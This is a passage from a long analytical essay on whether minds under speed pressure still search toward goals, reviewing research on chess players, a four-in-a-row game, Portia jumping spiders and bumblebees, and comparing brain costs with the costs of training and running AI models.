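Experiments on planning are more relevant than the problem of finding a ball's price, which also isn't search because the person has no options to compare. *The Curse of Planning* reports that people given a demanding second task relied more on model-free learning and less on planning, which suggested that planning needs spare mental capacity. In two later studies with the same kind of task, people who had trained beforehand still chose like planners despite the second task.

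If the trained participants were planning, practice can make goal-directed search less demanding without replacing it with habit. That would count against the expectation that speed pressure eliminates search, because a mind could respond by searching more efficiently. But Akam, Costa and Dayan showed that model-free strategies can imitate planning in some tasks of this kind, and training gives people time to discover such strategies. A task whose structure changed after training would help separate the two explanations, much as the new letters did in Logan and Klapp's experiment.

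Similar caution applies to AI models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A model may write long reasoning without doing goal-directed search, or give a short answer without relying on a heuristic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast AI models, repeats psychologists' point about people that a process can be fast yet deliberate or slow yet automatic.

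Long visible reasoning may follow a fixed procedure, as long division does, or justify an answer that came from somewhere else. People also justify answers they reached in other ways. In a well-known puzzle, four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and participants choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The correct choice is A and 7, since a 7 with an A behind it would break the rule, but only about 10% of people choose it. Many pick A and 3, apparently because they appear in the rule, and then defend the choice by appealing to the logic of the task.

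A short answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have learned to give quickly the answers that a longer search would reach. Its behaviour would then still serve the search's goal in familiar situations. The model may also compare outcomes within the network without writing anything down, though the fixed number of layers that Millidge described limits how much it can do before each written step. So if training under a speed penalty shortens a model's visible reasoning, that alone is weak evidence that the model has become less goal-directed.

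The devaluation test suggests a better check. Suppose a model that books travel has learned to recommend a certain airline almost instantly. An experimenter could tell it that the airline has just cancelled all its flights and see whether the quick recommendation changes. If the recommendation stays the same, the model is probably using a stored response. A changed recommendation means that the model has either taken the outcome into account or has a rule about cancelled flights. To tell these apart, the experimenter would need to present obstacles that training is unlikely to have covered and check whether the model still finds a way to get the traveller there.

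## Search and pattern recognition in chess and other games

An animal that has practised a simple task long enough can replace search with a stored response. Chess is a harder case, because even after decades of practice a player keeps reaching positions she has never seen. Psychologists have argued since the 1940s about whether strong players mainly recognise good moves or mainly look further ahead.

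### What strong players remember

In 1946 the psychologist Adriaan de Groot reported experiments in which chess players thought aloud while choosing a move. He concluded that strong players build a tree of possible moves, following lines of play a short way at first and then returning to follow them further. Kuperwajs and colleagues recount that stronger and weaker players searched in the same way but considered different moves. Grandmasters usually turned to the most promising moves quickly, while weaker players often never considered the best one.

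De Groot also asked players to memorise positions and rebuild them, and stronger players placed more pieces correctly. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon added scrambled positions, many of them impossible in a real game. Players rebuilt the real positions better, which good general memory would not explain. Chase and Simon proposed that players store "chunks", groups of pieces that often occur together, along with typical moves and a rough idea of which side has the better position. A master might see a king, a rook and three pawns as one familiar defensive formation.

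Estimates suggest that a chess master knows 50,000 to 100,000 patterns with associated responses, a range that *Chess as a Behavioral Model* (2013) repeats. Learning even 50,000 in ten years would mean learning about 14 a day. Players need not store the patterns as pictures, since champions of blindfold chess, who play without seeing the board, typically report that they know where the pieces are without picturing them. Some strong masters find the sight of the board distracting when they think ahead.

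### What players lose when they hurry

Recognition is fast and search is slow, so researchers have tried to separate their effects by giving players less time. If strong players rely mainly on recognition, time pressure should make their play only slightly worse.

In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996), Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon studied world champion Garry Kasparov. He sometimes played about half a dozen masters or grandmasters at once, which left him little time for each move. His performance fell only slightly in these games, and Gobet and Simon took this as evidence that recognition matters more than search.

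Elo ratings measure chess players' strength, and are below 1000 for beginners and above 2500 for grandmasters. When Kasparov played several games at once, his rating fell from 2750 to 2646, so he would have scored only about 35% against his usual self. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, calculate that this drop would have taken him from first in the world to about tenth at the time, and to about 60th in the rankings when they wrote. The drop may understate what search contributes, because Kasparov still had some time to look ahead at each board. But switching between boards may have hurt his play in ways unrelated to search.

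In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (2004), Bruce Burns studied blitz tournaments, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game, less than 5% of the normal time. The order in which players finished accounted for 64 to 81% of the variance in the order of their ratings, which corresponds to correlations of 0.8 to 0.9. These correlations don't measure how much worse people play in blitz. If everyone played 300 points worse, the order would stay the same and the correlation would be perfect. The correlations may also be high partly because players who search quickly do well at both speeds.

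Calderwood and colleagues (1988) compared the quality of chess moves in blitz and slow games. Three masters played about as well in both, while three weaker players played worse in blitz. The expert who scored the moves found no difference between the two groups in the slow games, although the masters should have won almost every game against the weaker players. Since the scores didn't reflect this large gap in skill, they could easily have missed an effect of hurrying.

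Dennis Holding, the main early advocate of search, had players count backwards while choosing a move, which should disrupt search but leave recognition intact. The counting hurt experts more than novices. Van Harreveld and his co-authors found that ratings predicted results less well as games got faster, both on an online chess server and in world championship matches. They concluded that slow processes matter at least as much to strong players as to weak ones. But faster games also bring more accidents, which make results harder to predict regardless of how the players think.

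Chabris and Hearst (2003) reported that grandmasters made more and larger mistakes with about a minute per move than in slower games, and argued that search matters more than pattern-recognition theory allows. Gobet replied in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* (2003) that the theory had never excluded search. According to *Templates in Chess Memory* (1996), the theory also explains the selective search that players use when they have time to play at a higher level.

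The strongest evidence on grandmasters comes from Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*. They compared 104 pairs of games from tournaments in which 20 grandmasters played. Each pair was one slow game and one blitz game between the same opponents. A chess program measured, in pawns, how much worse each move was than the best alternative.

| | Slow games | Blitz games |
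|---|---|---|
| Average time per move | 3 minutes | 7.5 seconds |
| Moves the program could improve on | 20% | 27% |
| Average loss on those moves | 0.98 pawns | 1.45 pawns |
| Average loss over all moves | 0.20 pawns | 0.38 pawns |

When grandmasters had a twenty-fourth as much time, the program still could not improve on 73% of their moves, compared with 80% in slow games. Recognition, perhaps with a little quick search, therefore accounts for most of their good moves. But their average loss nearly doubled, and 18 of the 20 played worse, so the extra time mainly prevented serious mistakes.

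Chess players also change their minds when they think longer. Moxley and colleagues (2012) gave players five minutes per position and asked them to think aloud. Both stronger players (average rating 2194) and weaker ones (1836) ended up choosing better moves than the ones they mentioned first. On easy positions, the stronger players kept their first idea 73% of the time and the weaker ones 50%. On difficult positions, they kept it 22% and 25% of the time. If expertise consisted mainly of recognising the right move, the stronger players should have kept their first idea more often on difficult positions too.

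Vidulich and Tsang also studied seven world champions in 11 title matches. Each player had 150 minutes for the first 40 moves. The champions averaged more than six minutes a move between moves 11 and 20 but less than two just before the deadline, and their mistakes grew as they sped up. After move 40, when they received more time, they slowed down and made fewer mistakes.

Moves that took under a minute were generally better than slower ones, except just before the deadline. The champions apparently knew which positions they could handle quickly. But a fast move does not prove that a player relied on recognition, since she may have worked out her reply while her opponent was thinking.

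### Planning depth in a simpler game

Chess is so complex that researchers have struggled to build models that predict an individual player's moves, which makes it hard to tell how far ahead the player looks. van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a simpler game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules are quick to learn, but the game has about 12 million billion possible positions, far too many for anyone to memorise.

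Their model of a player scores a position by counting patterns that could lead to four in a row and weighting each one. It then runs a best-first search with pruning, as some of the heuristic models did in the spider experiments. Suppose move A scores 2.3 and move B scores 1.8. The model searches A first, including the opponent's replies. If the best reply lowers A's score to 0.3, B has the higher score, so the model searches B next. The model also sometimes misses a pattern at random, as an inattentive person would.

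The researchers fitted the model to games between 40 people. It predicted 40.8% of held-out moves, compared with 4% for a random guess among 25 empty squares. They compared it with 22 alternatives and found that predicting people's choices required the patterns, the search and the lapses of attention. Observers who knew the game could tell the model's moves from people's only 55.4% of the time.

The model's search also predicted data that the researchers had not used to fit it. It correlated at 0.35 with how long people took over a move and at 0.54 with where they looked on the board, although only ten people took part in the eye-tracking. This is good evidence that players were searching in roughly the way the model does. Predicting moves well would not be enough to show this, because a formula could do that without having much to do with how people think.

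Thirty people then played for five sessions. The researchers defined planning depth as the length of the sequence of best moves for both sides that the model had found by the time it chose a move. This depth grew by about one move, even though people played faster in the later sessions. Their ratings rose by 90 points, enough to beat their earlier selves about 63% of the time. Deeper planning accounted for 36 of those points and fewer oversights for 46, while slightly worse pattern weights lowered the ratings by about 7, which leaves about 15 points of the gain unexplained.

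An analysis of 1,000 people who played the game on a phone app gave a similar result. Between their first and fifth blocks of 20 games, practice increased their planning depth by almost one move. It also improved the pattern weights that the search relies on for quick evaluation, probably because these weights started out worse than those of the laboratory players.

Players who learn a pattern missing from the model might appear to search more deeply. The researchers cannot rule this out, but their result held in several versions of the model. They are less certain how deeply players search. Their estimate of four to six moves is higher than players report, partly because the model often keeps searching after its choice is settled. A better stopping rule lowers the estimate, but the estimated depth still increases with practice.

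In a separate experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. They planned about 0.6 of a move deeper with 20 seconds than with 5, but did not play any better. They also overlooked more patterns with 20 seconds, which may have cancelled the benefit of looking further ahead. Practice increased planning depth more than quadrupling the time limit did, although the two experiments had different participants.

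van Opheusden and colleagues suggest a reason. Better players were especially good at remembering the patterns that the model uses to score a position. If they recognise those patterns faster, they can evaluate more positions in the same time and so search deeper. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, also describe the study as showing that players search more deeply as they improve, which is notable because Gobet has been a leading defender of the pattern theory. They note that the game is relatively simple.

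### Where players spend their time

Looking further ahead in every position would waste time, since many positions have an obvious move. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) examined whether players think longer when thinking helps more. They used 519 million moves from about 12.5 million games on the website Lichess. For each position, the chess program Stockfish picked a move after a very shallow search and again after a deep one. The researchers measured the benefit of thinking as the difference in estimated winning chances between the two moves.

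Under all 11 time limits, players spent longer on moves where deep search would help more. In ten-minute games they took about 6.7 seconds longer when deep search would raise their chance of winning by 40 percentage points than when it would not help. In one-minute games the difference was about 0.67 seconds. The link was only modestly stronger among better players, and it was weak within a single player's game, with correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.2.

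The link between the benefit of thinking and the time players spend on it is weak, partly because players can't know the benefit in advance. Russek and colleagues therefore also estimated how much a player could expect to gain from thinking, given how uncertain the value of each move was. This estimate predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did. Players slowed down in uncertain positions even when deep search would only have confirmed their first choice, which is sensible because they couldn't have known that beforehand.

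The researchers also measured how much using time reduced a player's chances of winning, by comparing how often players won from similar positions with more or less time left. Each further second reduced those chances by more than the last, especially when the clock was low. Broadly as this would imply, players thought longer when thinking was more beneficial, but their thinking time rose more and more slowly as the benefit grew. However, they adjusted to the time remaining less than the best strategy would. They were slowest in the middle of the game, perhaps partly because they had prepared their openings.

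Russek's data average over millions of different positions. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, examined two positions that many players had reached, with about 12,000 moves from each. Deep search brought no benefit in the first position but raised the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points in the second. When players had more time available, they increased their thinking time much more in the second position, and their moves improved only there.

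Weaker players gained the most from extra time in that second position. Stronger players already found good moves under the strictest limit and generally spent less time on both positions. This appears to contradict Holding's finding that disrupting search hurts experts more, but two positions are too few to settle the matter. Strong players have little to gain from more time on a position they can solve in seconds, and a harder one might have given the opposite result.

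### Why better patterns can mean more search

Stored patterns help a player search by limiting the options she has to consider. If she can evaluate 81 positions before she has to move and considers nine options at every step, she can look only two steps ahead (9 × 9 = 81). If her patterns reduce the options to three, she can look four steps ahead (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81). If they also let her evaluate three times as many positions in the same time, she can look five steps ahead.

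*Templates in Chess Memory* describes two ways that recognising patterns helps a player search. Recognising an open file (a column without pawns) suggests moving a rook there, which saves some look-ahead. Very few searches reach checkmate, so the player also has to evaluate the position where she stops, and recognising patterns there helps her judge whether the line was worth following.

Better stored knowledge can still reduce search. In the model from *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, it does so by leaving less uncertainty for planning to remove. This contradicts the finding that practised players search more deeply, unless the effect of skill on search depends on which kind of uncertainty skill removes.

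An example with invented numbers shows how. A player can make a safe move with a 50% chance of winning or sacrifice a piece. The sacrifice is equally likely to be good, with a 70% chance of winning, or bad, with a 30% chance. Sometimes she recognises at once which it is, and then search adds nothing. Otherwise she can look ahead and judge the resulting position, correctly with probability p. She sacrifices only if the position looks good, which happens half the time, so looking ahead raises her chance of winning by 20p − 10 percentage points.

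| Player | Recognises the answer at once | Judges correctly after looking ahead | Gain from looking ahead when she doesn't recognise it | Average gain over all positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0% | 55% | 1 | 1 |
| Club player | 30% | 80% | 6 | 4.2 |
| Master | 60% | 95% | 9 | 3.6 |

If the time needed to look ahead is worth 2 percentage points, the beginner should not look ahead, because she can't judge what she finds. The master should look ahead whenever she does not recognise the answer. She gains more each time than the club player does, but she needs to look ahead less often, so her average gain is smaller than the club player's. This matches an intermediate proposal that Kuperwajs and colleagues mention, in which better search turns novices into experts and better recognition turns experts into grandmasters.

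Evidence from other tasks also suggests that people adjust their search to what the problem requires and what they know. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* proposes that people new to a game simulate it quickly and without looking far ahead, whereas its model of an experienced player, based on the four-in-a-row data, searches about five moves deep. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people collected gems in problems that required one to eight steps of planning. At each required depth, the model that best matched their first attempts looked ahead only that far.

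In these games, unlike in the rat's lever box, practice usually makes search more selective and accurate without eliminating it. This seems to be because the games present many different situations, just as a large N makes search worthwhile in the toy model. In timed chess, each second used on one move also leaves less time for the others, so strong players save time on easy moves to use on hard ones.

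This weakens Vendrov's argument that a network of fixed size can usually make better use of its computation by running better heuristics. A better heuristic for evaluating positions can also make each step of search more valuable, so the best choice under speed pressure may be a good heuristic with a little search on top. This combination suits chess better than most of life, because the rules of chess are fixed and a player can work out exactly what each move does to the board. When a person has to guess the results of her actions, errors build up with every step she imagines, and looking further ahead may help much less.

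## Planning in spiders, bees and other small-brained animals

Small animals are a harder test of the third premise of the argument from brains, that brains search toward goals anyway, because their brains have far fewer neurons than the roughly 85 billion a chess player searches with. If an animal with a brain smaller than a pinhead can plan a route, goal-directed search may need very few neurons.

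Cross, Carvell and colleagues (2020) point out in *Arthropod Intelligence?* that nobody has counted the neurons in a jumping spider's brain, so the best guide is an estimate for much larger spiders. The bumblebee figure comes from Science and Culture Today's *When Bumblebees Regrettably Cheat at Games* (2026), and the rat figure is a common estimate.

| Animal | Neurons in the brain |
|---|---|
| Human | About 85 billion |
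| Rat | About 200 million |
| Bumblebee | About 1 million |
| Jumping spider | Unknown, but larger spiders have tens of thousands |

A single neuron in a human brain often has thousands or tens of thousands of connections, so it can have about as many connections as a spider's whole brain has neurons.

### Telling a plan from a rule

Animals can behave cleverly by following simple rules. A spider that cannot reach its prey directly might just head for whatever nearby stem would bring it closer, and it would often get round an obstacle without comparing any routes. Three tests help to separate planning from a well-tuned rule:

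- New layouts: the animal succeeds in arrangements that it has never met.
- Choice before feedback: it chooses correctly before it can see whether its actions are working.
- Changed goals: it acts differently when the outcome is no longer worth having, as in the devaluation test for rats.

An animal could pass any one of these tests by following a good enough rule, so the case for planning is strongest when it passes all three.

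Researchers also disagree about what to assume before they have evidence. Many start from the simplest explanation and require strong evidence to abandon it. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* recommends starting from what biologists already know about the species. Jumping spiders and wolf spiders have the largest brain regions for learning and memory of any arachnids, and the jumping spider *Portia* hunts many kinds of prey that behave differently from one another. It is therefore reasonable to expect *Portia* to behave flexibly, though experiments still have to show that it does.

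### The spider that takes the long way round

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that eat other spiders, often by raiding their webs. In the field, *Portia* may take a detour of more than a metre to reach its prey, sometimes moving away from it at first. *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes* (Tarsitano and Jackson, 1997) describes laboratory experiments on this behaviour.

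Each spider started on a platform 25 centimetres high, from which it could see a dead spider in one of two raised dishes. A bent metal rod led from the foot of a pole to each dish. To reach the prey, the spider had to climb down, walk across the floor and climb the correct pole. It lost sight of the prey when it left the platform and did not see it again until well along the route. Some layouts required the spider to walk directly away from the prey, or past the wrong pole to reach the right one.

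Tarsitano and Jackson tested 624 spiders on 12 layouts. They had raised all the spiders in the laboratory and tested each only once, so none could have learned the answer. They chose at random which dish held the prey, removed its smell and wiped the apparatus with acetone between tests. The layouts formed six pairs, and the two layouts in each pair differed in which dish held the prey. In five pairs, the spiders that climbed a pole chose the correct one significantly more often than the wrong one. In the sixth, too few spiders climbed either pole to tell.

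Many spiders in the other layouts also chose neither pole, and most of these wandered before walking off. Tarsitano and Jackson suggest that *Portia* attempts a detour only when it can make out the route with enough confidence. The results therefore describe only the spiders that attempted a detour, and those that never tried may not have known where to go.

In a later experiment, reported in *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators*, Cross and Jackson (2016) tested 15 species on a platform surrounded by water, which these spiders avoid. Two walkways led off the platform, but only one led to prey. According to Cross and colleagues, the experimenters removed the prey once the spider had left its viewing tower. Still, 251 spiders chose the correct walkway and 15 the wrong one, a success rate of 94%. The experimenters counted only spiders that first looked at the scene for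 long enough and then went straight to a walkway, so the rate for all spiders would be lower.

In *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary*, Cross and Jackson then tested whether spiders take a detour only when they need one. A long walkway always led to the prey, and in half the trials a short causeway did too. When the causeway was there, 49 of 60 spiders went to the side of the platform where it began. When it was missing, 38 of 60 went to the long walkway, and the other 22 went to the side facing the prey, where there was only water. The spiders took the causeway into account, but more than a third of those tested without it made a mistake a careful planner would avoid.

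The spiders' choices also depended on the goal. When the display held pieces of dead leaf, none of the 49 spiders took the walkway. In other experiments that Cross and colleagues review, a spider looked at its prey, and then a shutter hid the prey for 90 seconds. Fewer spiders attacked if a different kind of prey was there when the shutter rose, but turning the same prey to face another way made no difference. Spiders were also less likely to complete a detour if one prey item had become two while out of sight. They apparently remembered the number for up to 21 minutes.

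These experiments show that *Portia* remembers its goal. They are not devaluation tests, because the spider could see the new prey before it decided. In a closer equivalent, the spider would view two kinds of prey at the ends of two routes, eat one kind until it lost interest, and then choose a route with both kinds out of sight.

### A rule for the eyes

Tarsitano and Jackson looked for a simple rule that could explain the detours. They compared layouts in which the spider had to walk towards the prey or away from it, past the wrong pole or not, and clockwise or anticlockwise. None of these differences predicted how often spiders attempted the detour, and the researchers concluded that *Portia* uses no simple rule to choose its route. This is evidence against rules such as "walk towards the prey" or "climb the first pole you meet", but it does not exclude a rule about where the spider looks.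 The researchers suggested studying how the spider scans the scene before it leaves the platform.

A scanning rule could work as follows:

1. Look at the prey.
2. Follow the edge of whatever supports it, moving your gaze away from the prey.
3. If the edge stops in mid-air, return to the prey and follow another edge.
4. If the edge reaches the ground, walk to that spot.

A spider using this rule would find the correct pole in almost any layout without forming a picture of the whole apparatus. At each moment it would need only what it could see and a memory of where the prey was. Once it left the platform, it would need to remember only where to start climbing. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* gives a similar account, in which *Portia* plans the initial stage of its detour by scanning and holds that plan in working memory on the way.

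The rule would still count as minimal goal-directed search. The spider considers several routes, checks whether each connects to the prey, and takes one that does. It checks by eye, so it doesn't have to imagine its own journey. A person who traces a path through a printed maze with a finger, starting from the exit, searches the same way.

Nearly half of the spiders that climbed the wrong pole gave up at the top, although the prey was invisible from the top of either pole. This is harder to explain if a spider remembers only the start of its route. The spiders may have noticed that the next stretch did not match the route they had seen, or that it went in the wrong direction given where they remembered the prey. Experimenters could test for a fuller memory by letting a spider view two good routes and then blocking the one it chose. A spider that remembered both could go straight to the other.

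### What bees learn by trying

Bumblebees visit the same flowers repeatedly and become good at ordering their visits. In 2010 Mathieu Lihoreau and colleagues gave bees four artificial flowers, adding them one at a time so that visiting them in the order of discovery meant a long trip. With experience the bees abandoned that order and settled on a shorter main route, with two or three alternatives they used less often.

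A bee can visit four flowers in 24 orders, so it could find a good one by trial and error. Lihoreau and colleagues later proposed that a bee compares each trip with the shortest it has made. If its shortest trip is 100 metres and it then flies one of 80, it becomes more likely to repeat the new route. A later trip of 90 metres has no effect. The bee needs to remember one distance and one order of flowers, and does not have to predict the length of a route it has not flown.

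String pulling looks more like an understanding of cause and effect. Alem, Perry and colleagues (2016), in *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling*, put artificial flowers under a low transparent table, attached to strings that bees could pull to bring them out. None of 291 untrained bees managed it in their first five minutes. Of the 110 given a second chance, two succeeded, after moving the string by accident. Step-by-step training worked for 23 of 40 bees, and 15 of 25 succeeded after watching a trained bee.

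Alem and colleagues then coiled the string so that the first few tugs did not move the flower. All 27 bees that had only watched a demonstrator failed, which suggests that they needed to see the flower approach to keep pulling. Three of eight very experienced bees succeeded, perhaps because long practice had taught them to pull without waiting for a result, as it teaches a rat to press a lever.

Wen, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Does bumblebee preference of continuous over interrupted strings in string-pulling tasks*, let bees choose between a string attached to a flower and one with a gap in it. Untrained bees chose at chance, with 10 of 21 picking the attached string first. Trained bees made 76% of their pulls on the attached string and still preferred it when its colour changed. But they chose at chance when the experimenters coiled the strings, or when they had never been able to see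 the string and flower joined during training.

Wen and colleagues conclude that bees learn what a rewarding string and flower look like and choose whatever matches. This best explains the results as a whole, although the results with coiled strings are weaker evidence than those with hidden strings. A coil is harder to follow by eye, so a bee that understood strings might still fail to see which one was attached.

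Bees can also learn longer sequences that they do not discover alone. In 2024 Alice Bridges and colleagues built a box that a bee could open only by pushing one tab aside and then another. The first push earned nothing, so the experimenters had to reward it temporarily to train demonstrators. About a third of the bees that watched these demonstrators learned the whole sequence, and bees without a demonstrator never did. A planner that understood the box would have a reason to make the first push even without a reward. The failure of the bees without demonstrators therefore suggests that bees learn each step from its consequences or from other bees.

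### Do bees have a map?

In 2005 Randolf Menzel and colleagues caught honeybees, released them somewhere else and tracked them by radar. The bees first flew in the direction that would have been right from the place of capture, then searched, and then often flew straight to the hive or to a feeder. Menzel and colleagues inferred that bees have a map-like memory of the area, which would let them work out new routes.

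Holk Cruse and Rüdiger Wehner replied in 2011 with a model that takes new shortcuts without a map. It stores directions, distances and remembered views separately, without combining them into one picture of the landscape. In 2014 another group reported that bees got home even after anaesthesia had shifted their internal clocks, which disrupts navigation by the sun. Critics answered that the bees could have steered by the skyline. Even if bees do have a map, that would not show that they plan, because they could use it only to look up the way home. To plan with it, they would have to compare possible journeys.

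### Rolling a ball to reach a flower

In 2017 Olli Loukola and colleagues trained bumblebees to roll a ball to a target for sugar water. Other bees watched a demonstrator move the farthest of three balls, because the experimenters had fixed the nearer two in place. When the observers had their turn, with all the balls free, they usually improved on the demonstration by moving the nearest ball, even if it was a different colour. But they may simply have preferred the closest ball, without comparing distances to the target.

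Loukola's group reported a harder test in June 2026. *Bumblebees show advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment* (Prisco, 2026) describes a low chamber in which bees could walk but not fly. The bees learned that a blue artificial flower held sugar, then pushed a foam ball off the flower to reach the sugar. Finally, the researchers moved the flower to the ceiling, above one of four pits that could hold the ball. About 75% of the bees rolled the ball under the flower and climbed onto the ball.

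The bees had not practised this solution, but pushing the ball had already earned them sugar. Bumblebees also like rolling balls, and Loukola told NPR's *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps* (2026) that the bees might have succeeded through play, without understanding anything. He also said that some bees made more errors before they succeeded. This seems to conflict with lead author Akshaye Bhambore's claim to Prisco that the bees solved the task without trial and error.

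The group ran two further experiments to address such objections. According to Refractor's *Bumblebees can solve problems like big-brained vertebrates*, 16 of 22 bees succeeded when they had to push the ball through an opening before they could reach the flower's side. In the other, the researchers let bees see the flower above one of two compartments and then hid it, and 23 of 30 bees rolled the ball into the correct compartment. SciTechDaily's *Bumble Bees Solve an Insect Version of a Famous Primate Intelligence Test* reports that the researchers put the ball in place under red light, which bees cannot see.

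If the bees were guessing, 23 or more out of 30 would succeed only about three times in a thousand. But seven of the 23 successful bees tried the wrong side first, which may have given them feedback. If the seven bees that ended up in the wrong compartment all went there directly, the direct choices split 16 to 7, and guessing would do at least that well about one time in 20. The experiment is good evidence that bees remember where the flower was and move the ball accordingly, but weaker evidence that they work out the whole solution before they start.

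A very few bees ignored the ball and tried to drink while hanging from the ceiling. *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems* (Kovac, 2026) describes this as cheating. It is weak evidence that the bees' behaviour was goal-directed, since a bee that was only playing with balls would have no reason to do it. But a bee that had learned to be attracted to blue flowers might also try to reach one any way it could.

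### Grading the cases

The table applies the three tests to these experiments. "Untested" means that the experiments did not change how much the animal wanted the outcome.

| Behaviour | New layout | Choice before feedback | Changed goal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Portia* choosing a detour | Yes | Yes | Partly | Good evidence of search |
| Bees rolling a ball under a flower | Yes | Partly | Untested | Promising, but needs replication |
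| Honeybees finding their way after release | Yes | Yes | Untested | Disputed |
| Bees moving the nearest ball | Partly | Partly | Untested | A simple preference may explain it |
| Bees shortening their routes | Yes | No | Untested | Trial and error |
| Bees opening a two-step box | No | No | Untested | Learned sequence |
| Bees pulling strings | Mostly no | No | Untested | Learned association |

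The ranking does not mean that spiders are cleverer than bees, because most of the bee experiments are about learning, at which bees excel, while the *Portia* experiments were designed to exclude it. An experiment that gave bees one look at two routes might change the ranking.

### How little search needs

If *Portia*'s brain is like those of larger spiders, tens of thousands of neurons are enough to choose between routes by checking which one leads to a goal. Much of what the spider needs for this may be in its eyes, which resolve detail almost as well as a primate's. It also needs a routine for directing its gaze and a memory of the goal and of where to go first. The toy model's f could therefore be small for one kind of search, but it may be much larger for an animal that can search through many kinds of problem.

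*Portia* makes up for its small brain by taking its time. In Cross and Jackson's causeway experiment, a trial counted only if the spider spent at least four minutes looking at the important parts of the scene, and it could stay on the tower for up to an hour. Prey spiders sitting in their webs will often still be there when *Portia* arrives, so delay is not very dangerous. *Portia* is a good example of search in a very small brain, but a poor guide to what happens when every step of thought carries a penalty.

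Evolution gave *Portia* a method for finding detours, since spiders with no experience of them succeed on their first attempt. The correct pole depends on the layout in front of the spider, so evolution could not have supplied that too. Hubinger and colleagues similarly distinguished a program that can solve any maze from a list of turns through one. A precomputed rule can itself be a way of searching, so showing that a behaviour is innate does not rule out that the animal is searching for a way to its goal.

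There is some evidence that trial-and-error problem solving evolves in species that hunt by trial and error. Cross and colleagues placed spiders on a small island in a tray of water, which they could escape by leaping or swimming. The experimenters decided beforehand which method would work, and made waves that carried the spider forward or pushed it back accordingly. Seven species that catch other spiders by plucking their webs, trying different signals until one works, tended to repeat a successful escape method and abandon a failed one. Two related species that do not hunt this way showed no sign of this pattern.

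Populations of one *Portia* species differed in the same way. Spiders from a rainforest with many kinds of prey used trial and error more readily, both on webs and on the island, than spiders from a pine forest with fewer kinds. The toy model predicts this pattern as N, the number of different situations, grows. The evidence is suggestive at best, because it covers only nine species and two populations, and the species share much of their ancestry. Trial and error also needs less neural machinery than planning, because the animal can observe the result of each attempt instead of predicting it.

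Cross and colleagues think very small brains probably favour abilities specialized for one kind of problem, although they treat specialized and general ability as two ends of a continuum. *Portia*'s skill at choosing routes gives little reason to expect it to plan anything else. The third premise of the argument from brains holds even in a tiny brain, but only for search that evolution has closely adapted to the animal's way of life.

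## How the costs of brains compare with the costs of training and running AI

The jumping spider *Portia* can spend up to an hour planning a route because its prey will usually still be there. Whether the time and energy used in thinking discourage it depends on who bears the loss and whether the loss affects which minds survive. A spider that wastes time or energy has fewer offspring, so natural selection acts on the waste directly. If a language model writes ten pages of reasoning to add two numbers, its developer pays for the electricity, but training makes the model briefer only if the objective penalizes the waste.

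The fifth premise of the argument from brains, that AI training resembles evolution and learning in the respects that matter, therefore has to be checked one cost at a time. The table pairs each cost with its closest AI counterpart. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces each token by running once through all its layers, a process called a forward pass.

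| Cost for a brain | Nearest counterpart in AI | Who pays in AI | Does it affect which parameters training selects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing and feeding tissue | Parameters, and the fixed computation behind every output | The developer | Only as a size limit that the developer sets in advance |
| Extra energy for a spell of thinking | More tokens of reasoning | The developer or the customer | Only if training penalizes length or cuts off long answers |
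| Reaction time | Serial depth (the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another) and waiting time | The user who waits | Depth limits each pass, but waiting time usually has no effect |
| Attention taken from other activities | Chips taken from other requests | The developer and other customers | Usually not |
| Years of growth and learning | Training | The developer, once for all copies | Through the size of the training budget |

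An animal with more neurons has to eat more throughout its life. Gradient descent usually changes the values of a network's parameters without removing any, and a standard network does the same number of multiplications for an easy token as for a hard one, so a network that leaves half its capacity idle does no less computation. Developers do select on size by comparing models and dropping those that are too expensive to run, but they compare far fewer designs than evolution acts on.

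A developer can also train a network once and copy it almost for free, whereas every animal has to grow its own brain, and most of what it learns is lost when it dies. If training costs $100 million and the copies produce ten billion answers, training adds one cent to the cost of each answer. In the toy model, a large f, the resources needed to build the ability to search, is therefore less of an obstacle for a developer than for an animal.

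Competition for attention in the human mind has a less exact counterpart in AI. The neuroscientist Markus Meister told Scientific American that "in practice, we can have only one thought at a time", whereas a chip can serve many requests at once. Long reasoning for one customer still takes capacity from others, but the delays to their answers do not enter the training signal. The closer parallel is within a single forward pass, where operations a network uses for search are unavailable for anything else.

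### A hundred steps in half a second

People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron takes a few milliseconds for each basic operation, so *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* infers that the brain does such tasks in about a hundred time steps. Billions of neurons can work at the same moment, but no more than about a hundred can act one after another in that time. *Cached Thoughts* argues that anyone programming such slow hardware would store results and look them up as often as possible.

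The limit on steps is strict only for quick reactions. Signals can circulate through the brain repeatedly, so a person who thinks for a minute can take about 12,000 steps at the same rate.

Comparing the hundred steps with a network's layers requires deciding what counts as a step. Clicking "print" on a computer, an example from a University of Hong Kong philosophy text, is one step for the user and many for the machine. The text adds that conventional programs can also carry out several steps at once.

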